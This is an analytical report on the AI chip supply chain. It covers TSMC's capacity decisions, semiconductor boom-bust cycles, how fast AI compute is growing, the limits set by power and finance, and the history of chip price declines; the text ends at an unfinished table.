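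In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its results and forecasts imply sales of about $176 billion for the year, so it is investing roughly 35 percent of its revenue. Analysts expect it to invest more in 2027. Zhang reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS forecasts $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion.

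TSMC had nearly 25 building projects in progress worldwide in October. It plans to build 13 fabs for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six more abroad. In July it added $100 billion to its investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would probably pay for four or more factories, including packaging plants. If it pays for four, they will cost an average of $25 billion each.

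### Why they build less than customers ask for

Wei told analysts in July that TSMC does not just add up its customers' forecasts. Each customer may be telling the truth, Wei said, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three AI companies each reasonably expect to win half of a market, their combined forecasts will include enough chips to serve one and a half times that market. TSMC therefore also consults the cloud companies that buy from its customers and checks whether their data centres and server racks will be ready for the chips.

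Patel thinks this caution grows at each step of the supply chain. An AI company asks for computing power, Nvidia plans for a little less than that, and suppliers further down plan for less again, sometimes half. Many of these suppliers have lived through earlier busts and expect less AI growth than the AI companies do. Some buyers were also slow to order. Patel says Google asked TSMC for many more wafers only after others had reserved them, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

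Even a chip maker that believes its customers can sensibly hold back, because the costs of building too much and too little fall on different companies. Imagine a fab that costs $20 billion and runs for five years. It earns $6 billion a year after running costs if demand stays high, but only $1 billion a year if demand collapses as it opens. Leaving out interest, the owner gains $10 billion in the good case and loses $15 billion in the bad one. If p is the chance that demand stays high, the owner breaks even when

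10p = 15(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6.

The chip maker should therefore build only if it thinks the boom has more than a 60 percent chance of lasting. An AI company might want the fab even at 40 percent, because it would earn large profits from the extra chips and lose nothing if the fab stood half empty. The two can disagree even if both are sensible and well informed.

Competition limits how cautious a chip maker can be about adding capacity, since a rival may build it instead. Wei said in October that TSMC does not want to leave business to others. But rivals can take customers only slowly, because a customer needs about five years to change foundries.

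TSMC also keeps some freedom to change its plans. Wei gave no dates for the new Arizona factories and said the schedule would depend on the market. Morningstar suspects TSMC is being vague so it can slow down if AI construction pauses. A company can also build a factory's shell early and order most of the machines later. For a $20 billion fab, the shell costs only $4–8 billion, and having it ready could save a year or more. This works less well when machines are scarce, because the company then has to order them early too.

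### Boom and bust

Chip makers have good reason to fear a collapse in sales. World chip sales fell by 32 percent in 2001, 12 percent in 2019 and 8 percent in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Sales usually swing most for memory chips, where different makers' products are nearly interchangeable.

A cycle often begins with a shortage. Prices rise, and several companies decide to build fabs at about the same time. The new fabs take two or three years to start producing chips, so prices stay high and encourage more building. When the fabs open, they add a lot of supply within a short period. By then demand may have weakened, partly because customers who ordered extra chips during the shortage are using up their stocks.

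Chip prices can fall a long way before anyone cuts production. The fab is already paid for, so its owner loses less by running it than by closing it, as long as sales cover materials, electricity and wages. Eventually companies reduce output and cancel new projects, which leaves the industry with too little capacity when demand recovers.

The memory market went through such a cycle in 2022 and 2023. People had bought many computers and phones during the pandemic, and memory makers had expanded to supply them. Demand then dropped while buyers still held large stocks. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and it went from a profit of $8.7 billion to a loss of $5.8 billion. Its gross margin that year was about minus 9 percent, so on average it sold chips for less than they cost to make. Micron cut its investment from about $12 billion to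 $7 billion, and SK Hynix announced that it would cut its own by more than half.

Those cuts came just as demand for AI chips began to grow rapidly. A memory fab started in 2023 could have opened in 2025 or 2026, when HBM was scarce. The downturn probably made the later shortage worse, though chip makers would have needed unusual foresight to build for AI in 2023. By July 2026 memory was so profitable that Wei joked about being jealous of one memory company's 86 percent gross margin.

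New capacity could again arrive after a boom has ended. The machines that ASML plans to ship in 2028 will reach full production in 2029 or later. Wei expects strong demand until about 2029 or 2030 but said there might be a dip before then.

### Sharing the risk

Customers can get more capacity by taking on part of the loss a chip maker would suffer in a bust. In the example above, suppose an AI company pays the chip maker $6 billion in advance, which it gets back as chips if demand stays high and forfeits if demand collapses. The chip maker's possible loss falls from $15 billion to $9 billion, while its possible gain stays at $10 billion. The chip maker now breaks even when the chance of a lasting boom is 47 percent, down from 60 percent.

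A long contract can have a similar effect if the customer has to pay whether or not it still wants the chips. ASML said in July 2026 that logic and memory makers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which encouraged the chip makers to order machines further ahead. These contracts only help if the customer can pay, and a young AI company may run out of money in a bust, when the chip maker needs the payments.

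Some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines. Customers of ASML, which makes those machines, did something similar in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought a combined 23 percent of the company and gave it about €1.4 billion for research, partly to speed up EUV. The machines still did not enter mass production until around 2020. Customers can persuade a supplier to expand by funding it, but the money may do little to speed up difficult engineering work.

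A customer could even build its own fab. Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to make chips for Tesla's cars and robots and for SpaceX. Asked about Terafab in April 2026, Wei warned that there is no shortcut in the foundry business, Focus Taiwan reported. In October TSMC was discussing using Terafab's capacity, provided that TSMC ran the factory. Under such a deal, the customer would carry much of the financial risk and TSMC would supply the experience.

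Governments share the risk through subsidies. The United States set aside about $39 billion for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, less than TSMC alone plans to invest in 2026. Subsidies can move a factory from one country to another without adding to the world's total capacity. The American subsidies also did not remove the need for permits. Before Congress passed the law, VerWey argued that the government should speed up approvals as well as provide money, and the delays to the subsidised plants in New York and Indiana support that view.

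## How fast AI compute grows and what delays do to it

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers. Epoch AI, which published both figures in October 2026, found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July.

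### Measuring the growth

The 2.5 refers to the flow of compute, which is the computing power sold in a period, while the stock is the total in existence. In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which it described as growth in total available capacity. The two figures are not a single series that slowed from 3.3 to 2.5, because the January figure also includes the surge of 2023.

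After a surge in sales, the stock of AI compute grows faster than annual sales for a few years. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the stock tripled in 2025 while new compute grew 2.7 times. The stock reached about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it must have started the year at 6.7 million, and sales added 13.3 million. Sales in 2024 were about 4.9 million, which leaves only 1.7 million from earlier years. The stock therefore grew almost fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If sales kept growing 2.7 times a year, the stock would grow 2.8 times in 2026, and its growth would then settle towards 2.7 times a year.

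Epoch AI estimates chip sales because chip companies seldom publish them. For Nvidia, it combines the company's reported revenue with estimates of chip prices, and checks the result against Nvidia's statements about shipments. Its figures for Amazon are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. An error of the same percentage every year wouldn't affect the estimated growth rate, though, because the ratio between any two years would still be right.

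The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but leaves out smaller makers and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. It also doesn't account for retired chips, which makes little difference because most of the stock is new.

H100-equivalents compare chips only by peak speed, which Epoch AI measures in 8-bit operations per second. One of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. But peak speed is a poor guide to performance on some kinds of work, such as generating text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so the processor may spend much of that time waiting for data. Software and the links between chips also affect real performance.

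Epoch AI has since built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understated that year's growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of almost 1.8.

### More spending and better chips

The computing power sold grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. You takes the historical improvement in the value of AI chips as about 30 percent a year, which gives

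1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times a year.

More recent data show a faster improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen 45 percent a year since 2023, or 49 percent after adjusting for inflation. Using the 45 percent figure, the product is almost exactly 2.5. This close match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment, and many chips go to other buyers. The true improvement could also be anywhere from about 36 to 66 percent a year after inflation.

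The balance between the two parts varies greatly from year to year. The table sums Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on the chips alone, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in computing power per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
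| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |

(The last column differs from You's figure of 2.7 for 2025, probably because these data give credit for other number formats as well as 8-bit.)

In 2024 buyers spent three times as much on AI chips as in 2023, mostly on the same models. In 2025 more than half of the growth in computing power came from getting more of it per dollar, as buyers switched to Blackwell. Its two main versions offered about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much per dollar as the H100.

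This arithmetic doesn't show what causes the growth. If customers double their spending while factories are full, prices may just double, which would halve the computing power per dollar, and customers would get no more compute than before. Extra spending buys extra compute only once chip makers have the capacity, and computing power per dollar improves mostly through new designs and processes. Capacity and these improvements both depend on the hardware manufacturing cycle.

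### What a delay costs

Suppose every AI chip reached its buyer three months later than it does now, and nothing else changed. Supply at any date would equal what it would otherwise have been three months earlier. With growth of 2.5 times a year, that is

2.5^(−0.25) ≈ 0.80

of the original amount, or 20 percent less.

| Delay | Shortfall at any date |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% |
| 3 months | 20% |
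| 6 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 60% |

A delay reduces the supply of AI compute by more when growth is faster. At the 2023 rate of sixfold growth a year, a three-month delay would reduce supply by 36 percent. But a constant delay doesn't change the growth rate. It therefore fits the weaker version of the claim that the manufacturing cycle limits AI compute, in which the same growth arrives later.

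The growth rate falls if the delays keep getting longer. If the delay grew by three months every year, only nine months of planned growth would arrive each year. Growth of 2.5 times a year would then slow to 2.5^0.75, or about 2.0 times a year.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, September 2025) predicted a slowdown of this kind. An AI company that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. One that needs up to $1 billion has to buy chips and wait about half a year. At around $3 billion it needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $300 billion it needs a new fab, which takes four to five years. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

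Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was expanding it about 2.2 times a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. They expect longer lead times to push this back to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would give only 2032 or 2033. Their delay is longer because, they argue, investors will want to see the returns from one stage of expansion before paying for the next, so the waits accumulate.

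Investors have been less cautious than that so far. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Edelman and Ho's lead times for fabs still look right, since TSMC estimates three to five years. But companies can start several stages at once, in which case a longer lead time doesn't have to slow growth.

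A lasting slowdown in compute growth could delay AI's abilities by more than it delays the chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's forecast of its own compute to project the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In this projection, agents manage month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests. The projection assumes that growth in compute has driven the trend, and the paper describes its experimental support for that assumption as limited.

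A delay to one product reduces AI compute less than a delay to the whole industry. Nvidia kept selling older chips while Blackwell slipped by about three months in 2024. Suppose half of a quarter's spending was meant for a new chip that does twice as much per dollar, and buyers spend it on the old chip instead. They get a third less computing power that quarter (1 unit instead of 1.5). One quarter's sales make up about a fifth of the total stock of computing power, so the stock ends up about 7 percent below plan, compared with 20 percent if every delivery slips. Buyers can switch to the old chip only if the foundry can make more of it, which was easier than usual in 2024 because Blackwell and the H100 share a process generation.

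### When sales stop growing

If the stock grows to 2.5 times its size in a year, the chips that existed at the start of the year make up 40 percent of the total at the end, and the other 60 percent is less than a year old. A stock this young keeps growing quickly for a while after sales level off.

The table shows three possible futures for a stock of AI compute that has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. In the middle case, buyers spend the same amount each year, but chips offer 45 percent more computing power per dollar than the year before. All three leave out retired chips.

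| | Sales keep growing 2.5 times a year | Spending stays flat, chips improve | Computing power sold stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of stock in year 1 | 150% | 111% | 92% |
| Year 2 | 150% | 76% | 48% |
| Year 3 | 150% | 63% | 32% |
| Stock after three years (start = 1) | 15.6 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

Financial analysts expect something close to the middle case from 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. The consensus forecast then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Forecasts that far ahead are weak evidence, but if spending did level off this way, the world would still end up with several times as much AI compute as it has now.

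Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, You estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. These figures are 20 and 40 percent below the total sold, close to the 20 and 37 percent that the delay calculation gives.

A gap of one quarter between sale and use is probably more accurate, since installation takes CoreWeave one to two months on average. But the gap can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, before the data centre's operator receives them.

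### How leading AI companies outgrow the supply

OpenAI's data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also became more efficient, so OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The world's total AI computing power only tripled in 2025, and OpenAI grew faster by taking a larger share of it.

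| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. If only 12 million were running, their share was about half. The rest served other AI developers and cloud customers, or ran systems such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements.

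A company can raise its share of the world's AI compute by renting existing chips, which does not increase the total. In 2026, for example, Anthropic greatly expanded its compute by agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

You argues that such growth has to end within a few years. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five. If the total instead grows 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI measured in October, the two companies would need all of it after about three and a half years, in 2029.

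To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the total supply to quadruple too. If chips improved by 45 percent a year, spending would have to grow 2.8 times annually (4 ÷ 1.45). It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $21 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current world output. You concludes that this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the date is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the remaining compute the leading companies can get. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and are unlikely to give up what they need for their own products. If they keep it, OpenAI and Anthropic would hit the limit before they reached 80 percent. However, AI companies can keep improving their models with a fixed amount of compute, so a slowdown in hardware would not stop progress.

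Leading companies have so far partly escaped the limits of the manufacturing cycle by outbidding other users for chips. As their share of the chip supply rises, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can make chips, so it will better reflect the pace of the manufacturing cycle.

### Chips, electricity or money

Buyers appear to want much more AI compute than they can get. Google's reported token use and one estimate of use across all providers have both grown about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a given model grows about 3.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The comparison is rough because many of those tokens come from small models that need little compute. Rental prices also point to a shortage. According to a May 2026 report by You, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent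 that year.

A working GPU needs a chip, electricity and someone to pay for both, so higher rents don't show which of these is scarce. If electricity were the tightest limit, unused chips would pile up and chip makers would lose orders. Instead, leading-edge wafers, packaging and memory were all in short supply across the industry in late 2026. Power can still be the main obstacle at a particular site.

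Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* puts the 2030 figure at 1,000, Asianet Newsable reported. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple. It lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips among the obstacles, along with slow permits and grid connections.

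More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it greatly overstates the demand from AI. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

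Electricity will matter more if compute keeps growing at its recent rate. The AI chips sold by January 2026 could draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Data centres need about twice as much power as their chips, which brings the total to roughly 20 gigawatts. Growth of 2.5 times a year for five years would multiply compute by 98. If chips became 30 percent more energy-efficient each year, the power needed would still rise 26-fold, to more than 500 gigawatts, compared with the average of 477 gigawatts that the United States generated in 2023.

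The IEA's projection implies much slower growth in compute. If AI data centres use three times as much electricity in 2030 and chips are 3.7 times as efficient, compute grows 11-fold in five years, or about 1.6 times a year. The projection also allows for scarce chips and the state of the economy, so it doesn't prove that electricity will slow the growth. But compute can't keep growing 2.5 times a year until 2030 unless power supplies expand far faster than the IEA expects.

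Money is the third candidate. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23 percent. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that spending would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of that year. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. All five were still profitable, but a company whose capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep raising its spending.

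By late July 2026, the largest cloud companies and related firms such as Nvidia had already issued $225 billion of bonds that year, according to S&P Global figures in Fortune (2026). Fortune also cites other analyses that point to large debts outside the bond market.

Anthropic's expansion shows how much investors will lend to a company with a short record. The company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme. Investors had agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

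About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75 percent interest, while the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't protect, carries 8.5 percent. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

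Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The loans support that conclusion, but they also tie the companies involved more closely together. Broadcom earns money when Anthropic uses more TPUs and loses money if Anthropic can't pay for them. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the financing of AI was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. A financial limit may give little warning, because lenders can keep funding rapid growth until they lose confidence and then stop quickly.

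Chips therefore look like the tightest limit on the industry in late 2026. Electricity is more likely to be the tightest limit at the end of the decade. Lenders could lose confidence at any time, which would leave chip makers with the unused factories they fear.

### Earlier forecasts and what happened

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, found that a single training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chip production the second. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by international experts, relies on this study.

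The study estimated that, if chip supply were the only limit, one company could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. It assumed that a company could gather 10 to 40 percent of the world's supply, so the central estimate requires a world total of 250 million to 1 billion. To reach that total from 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 each year, which is slower than its recent growth.

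The study's forecast for power already looks too low. Its central estimate had data centre capacity in the United States growing from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030, or roughly 8 gigawatts a year. Patel's estimate for 2026 alone was about 20 gigawatts. Chips and memory have so far been scarcer than power across the industry, but the study was about the largest training runs in 2030, and it could still be right that power will limit those more than chips will.

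A second forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It predicted that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with a factor of about 1.65 from making more chips and 1.35 from making them more efficient (1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2).

| | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
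| Stock at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million sold |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million, if sales grow 2.5 times |
| AI data centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Largest AI company's share of compute | 15–20% at end of 2027 | About 11% at end of 2025 |

Dean's forecast of the stock was close for 2025 and probably too low for 2026. Dean also forecast that spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027, but it has run about a year ahead of that.

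Dean correctly predicted that packaging and memory would limit production, and thought wafers were very unlikely to do so before 2028. But wafers were in short supply by late 2026, partly because total demand grew faster than Dean expected.

Both forecasts relied partly on plans that suppliers had already announced. In early 2025, TSMC planned to expand packaging by about 60 percent a year, and Dean adjusted that rate only slightly. A year later, TSMC forecast growth of more than 80 percent a year. Suppliers can thus beat their published plans when they have a few years to respond. They can do this much less within a single year, because nearly all the machines they will use are already installed or on order.

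## How chip generations made computing cheaper

The area of one component on a chip shrank by a factor of about 400,000 between 1969 and 2014, according to *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017). Fabs process silicon by the wafer, so each component costs less to make when more fit on a wafer. For decades, a new process generation brought such a saving every two or three years. Economists agree that this made computing far cheaper, but they disagree about how much of the fall in prices came from better technology and whether the fall slowed after 2010.

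Computing was already getting cheaper before chips existed. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that it had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. The rapid improvement began with relays and vacuum tubes around the Second World War, more than a decade before the first integrated circuit.

### More transistors on a dearer wafer

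Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits the cost of making a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = cost of processing 1 mm² of working silicon × area per transistor

Each new chip generation traditionally shrank the smallest features by 30 percent in both directions, so a transistor needed about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If a square millimetre still cost the same to process, the cost per transistor halved. It therefore fell 21 percent a year when generations arrived every three years, and 29 percent a year when they arrived every two.

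In practice each new process costs more to run. When Intel moved from its 22 nm process in 2012 to 14 nm in 2014, the cost of processing a square millimetre rose by 29 percent, while the area per transistor fell by about 52 percent:

1.29 × 0.48 ≈ 0.62

Each transistor was therefore 38 percent cheaper, a fall of about 21 percent a year.

Chip makers used to offset the rising cost by moving to larger wafers, because many processing steps cost little more on a large wafer than on a small one. They last did this around 2002, when they adopted 300 mm wafers. Intel expected to move to 450 mm wafers at 22 nm, but chip makers never adopted them. By 2014, Intel's processing cost per square millimetre was two and a half times its 2002 level.

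Until about 2004, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so buyers got extra speed at no extra cost. Then chips became too hot to run any faster, so designers put several processor cores on each chip, but many programs could not make full use of the extra cores. Flamm finds that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests rose by about 60 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, but by only 17 to 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2016.

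### From three years to two

In his 2001 address to the American Economic Association, *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, Dale Jorgenson linked the timing of chip generations to the economic boom of the late 1990s. He argued that the product cycle, the time between one process generation and the next, had shortened from three years to two in 1995 because competition had intensified. Chip prices then fell faster. Computer prices did too, but they fell less than chip prices because chips made up under half of a computer's cost.

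Jorgenson's quality-adjusted prices for memory and logic chips show how fast prices fell over the longer run, but the printed figures contain an error. In the text, both series end in 1996, but the total declines match the annual rates only if the series run to 1999, the last year in the accompanying chart, and the rates are logarithmic. (A logarithmic decline of 54.1 percent leaves the price after one year at e^−0.541, or 58 percent, of its starting level, an ordinary fall of 42 percent.) *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* (Jorgenson 2004) repeats the numbers.

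| | Memory chips, from 1974 | Logic chips, from 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fell by a factor of | 27,270 | 1,938 |
| Annual rate as printed | 40.9% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary annual fall if the series ends in 1999 | 34% | 42% |
| Ordinary annual fall if it ends in 1996 | 37% | 50% |

Prices fell extremely fast under either interpretation, but the shorter cycle cannot alone explain the acceleration. By itself, it should have raised the annual fall in cost from 21 to 29 percent. Microprocessor prices actually fell by about 30 percent a year from 1988 to 1994 and by 63 percent a year from 1994 to 2001.

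Memory prices don't fit the thesis well either. In the data Flamm compiled, DRAM prices fell by about 45 percent a year from 1974 to 1985, when generations still came every three years. Over the next decade they fell by only 17 to 25 percent a year, partly because of trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Asian producers. In the late 1990s the decline sped up to 46 percent a year, which was a return to the earlier pace.

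The date of the change is also uncertain. The industry first put it at 1995 and later revised it to 1998, which is after prices had begun to fall faster. Byrne and colleagues date Intel's own change to 1994. By their count, Intel took an average of 2.9 years per generation before 1994 and 1.9 years over the next two decades.

### How the roadmap worked

A new process generation needs new scanners, light-sensitive coatings, masks, deposition machines and design software, all from different companies. A company that finishes early earns nothing from its part until the others are ready, and one that finishes late delays the rest. Each supplier therefore needs to know when the others will deliver.

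At first, Moore's law served as an informal timetable for new chip generations. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a formal one to speed up new generations and help American firms compete. Because many suppliers were abroad, the effort grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Teams of chip makers, equipment makers and materials producers met regularly to work out how fast they could advance together, and published the path they expected for about the next ten years.

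Flamm credits this coordination with shortening the time between chip generations for more than a decade, whereas Jorgenson credited competition. The two explanations are compatible, because pressure from foreign rivals led American firms to set up the roadmap. Intel also had its own reason to hurry. It had left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 it was adopting new processes three years later than memory makers. It caught up by 1997 by introducing a generation every two years while memory makers still took three. Part of the speed-up in microprocessors therefore came from Intel catching up, and could not continue once it had.

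Jorgenson (2007), in *The Emergence of the New Economy*, noted that the roadmap at the time was consistent with another decade of two-year cycles. Intel kept to that pace until 2014, but its next process, 10 nm, took about four years. The roadmap's last official edition, which was incomplete, appeared in 2012, and Intel and other main participants reportedly withdrew around that time.

### Why an old chip loses value

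Jorgenson had pointed out that no economic model explained how the product cycle affected prices. Aizcorbe and Kortum (2004) set out to provide one in *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry*. In their model, chip prices fall even if manufacturers never learn to make chips more cheaply.

Suppose buyers care only about performance, so that a chip twice as good is worth twice as much. If a company introduces a $600 chip that is twice as good as a two-year-old one, nobody will pay more than $300 for the old chip. Every existing chip therefore loses value at the rate at which new ones improve:

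price after t years = introduction price × e^(−gt)

Here g is the logarithmic rate of improvement. If each generation doubles performance, g is 0.23 with a three-year cycle and 0.35 with a two-year cycle, so prices fall by 21 or 29 percent a year, respectively. These are the same rates as in the cost calculation, but they now apply to chips whose manufacturing cost has not fallen.

A chipmaker keeps producing an old chip because it has already paid for the machines. It stops only when the extra revenue from one more chip no longer covers the running cost of making it. Since the chipmaker knows the price will fall, it invests only if early profits will cover the cost of the machines before the chip becomes worthless. If technology improves faster, each chip sells for a shorter time, so its starting price has to be higher.

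Aizcorbe and Kortum tested the model on Intel's processors. They assumed a running cost of $75 per chip, an investment of $486 for each unit of annual capacity, and a monopolist's profit margin for Intel. They then raised g from 0.24 to 0.58.

| | Pentium I (1993) | Model, slower progress | Pentium III (1999) | Model, faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction price | $753 | $775 | $608 | $1,070 |
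| Final price | $119 | $325 | $154 | $325 |
| Years on sale | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Annual price fall | 52% | 21% | 60% | 44% |

The model correctly predicts that faster progress shortens a chip's life and makes its price fall faster. It wrongly predicts higher introduction prices, though cheaper machines could have kept these down. A larger problem is that real chips lost value much faster than new chips gained transistors, even before the speed-up. Aizcorbe and Kortum suspect this is because some buyers will pay much more for the fastest chip, a premium that disappears when a faster one comes out. In the published version, Aizcorbe and Kortum (2005) claim only "partial support" for Jorgenson's thesis.

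### Costs and profit margins

A price can also fall because the seller accepts a smaller profit. The financial accounts of Intel and the memory maker Micron help separate this effect from falling costs.

Micron's cost per transistor fell by almost 25 percent a year from 1990 to 1995, and nearly twice as fast from 1995 to 2001. But its profit margin rose in the first period and shrank in the second, when the industry had built too much capacity. As a result, quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by 15 percent a year in the first period and 54 percent a year in the second. The swing in margins explains more of that difference than the faster fall in costs.

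Intel's chip prices fell faster after 1994, but changes in cost per transistor and profit margin together explain only about a quarter of the acceleration. The rest may have come from better chip designs and from buyers who would pay more for speed as the internet spread, or it may be partly measurement error. After 2001 prices again fell more slowly, although new chip generations kept arriving every two years. Intel's profits were recovering from the collapse of the technology boom, and this recovery again affected prices without any change in the pace of technology.

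Prices are therefore a poor measure of technical progress over periods of a few years. Jorgenson was probably right that technology sped up in the 1990s, but the price data overstate the speedup.

### Did prices stop falling?

Official US statistics show microprocessor prices falling by 48 percent a year in the early 2000s and by 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues argue that this apparent slowdown comes mostly from how statisticians measure prices.

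The official index follows the price of each model from one period to the next. This works if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones come out. Suppose Intel sells a $300 chip and a year later introduces one that is 50 percent faster, also for $300. If the old chip's list price stays the same, the official index records no change, although a buyer can get the same performance for a third less. Intel did cut the list price of every model from 2000 and 2001 within a year of its introduction, but it did so for only about 20 percent of models introduced after 2009.

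Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how price depends on quality and then tracks how the price of a chip of a given quality changes. They measured quality by scores on standard performance tests and used only prices from early in each chip's life, when buyers were most likely to pay the list price. Flamm also built a hedonic index, but measured quality by technical features such as clock speed and memory, and used list prices from each chip's whole life.

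| Period | Official index | Byrne and colleagues | Flamm |
|---|---|---|---|
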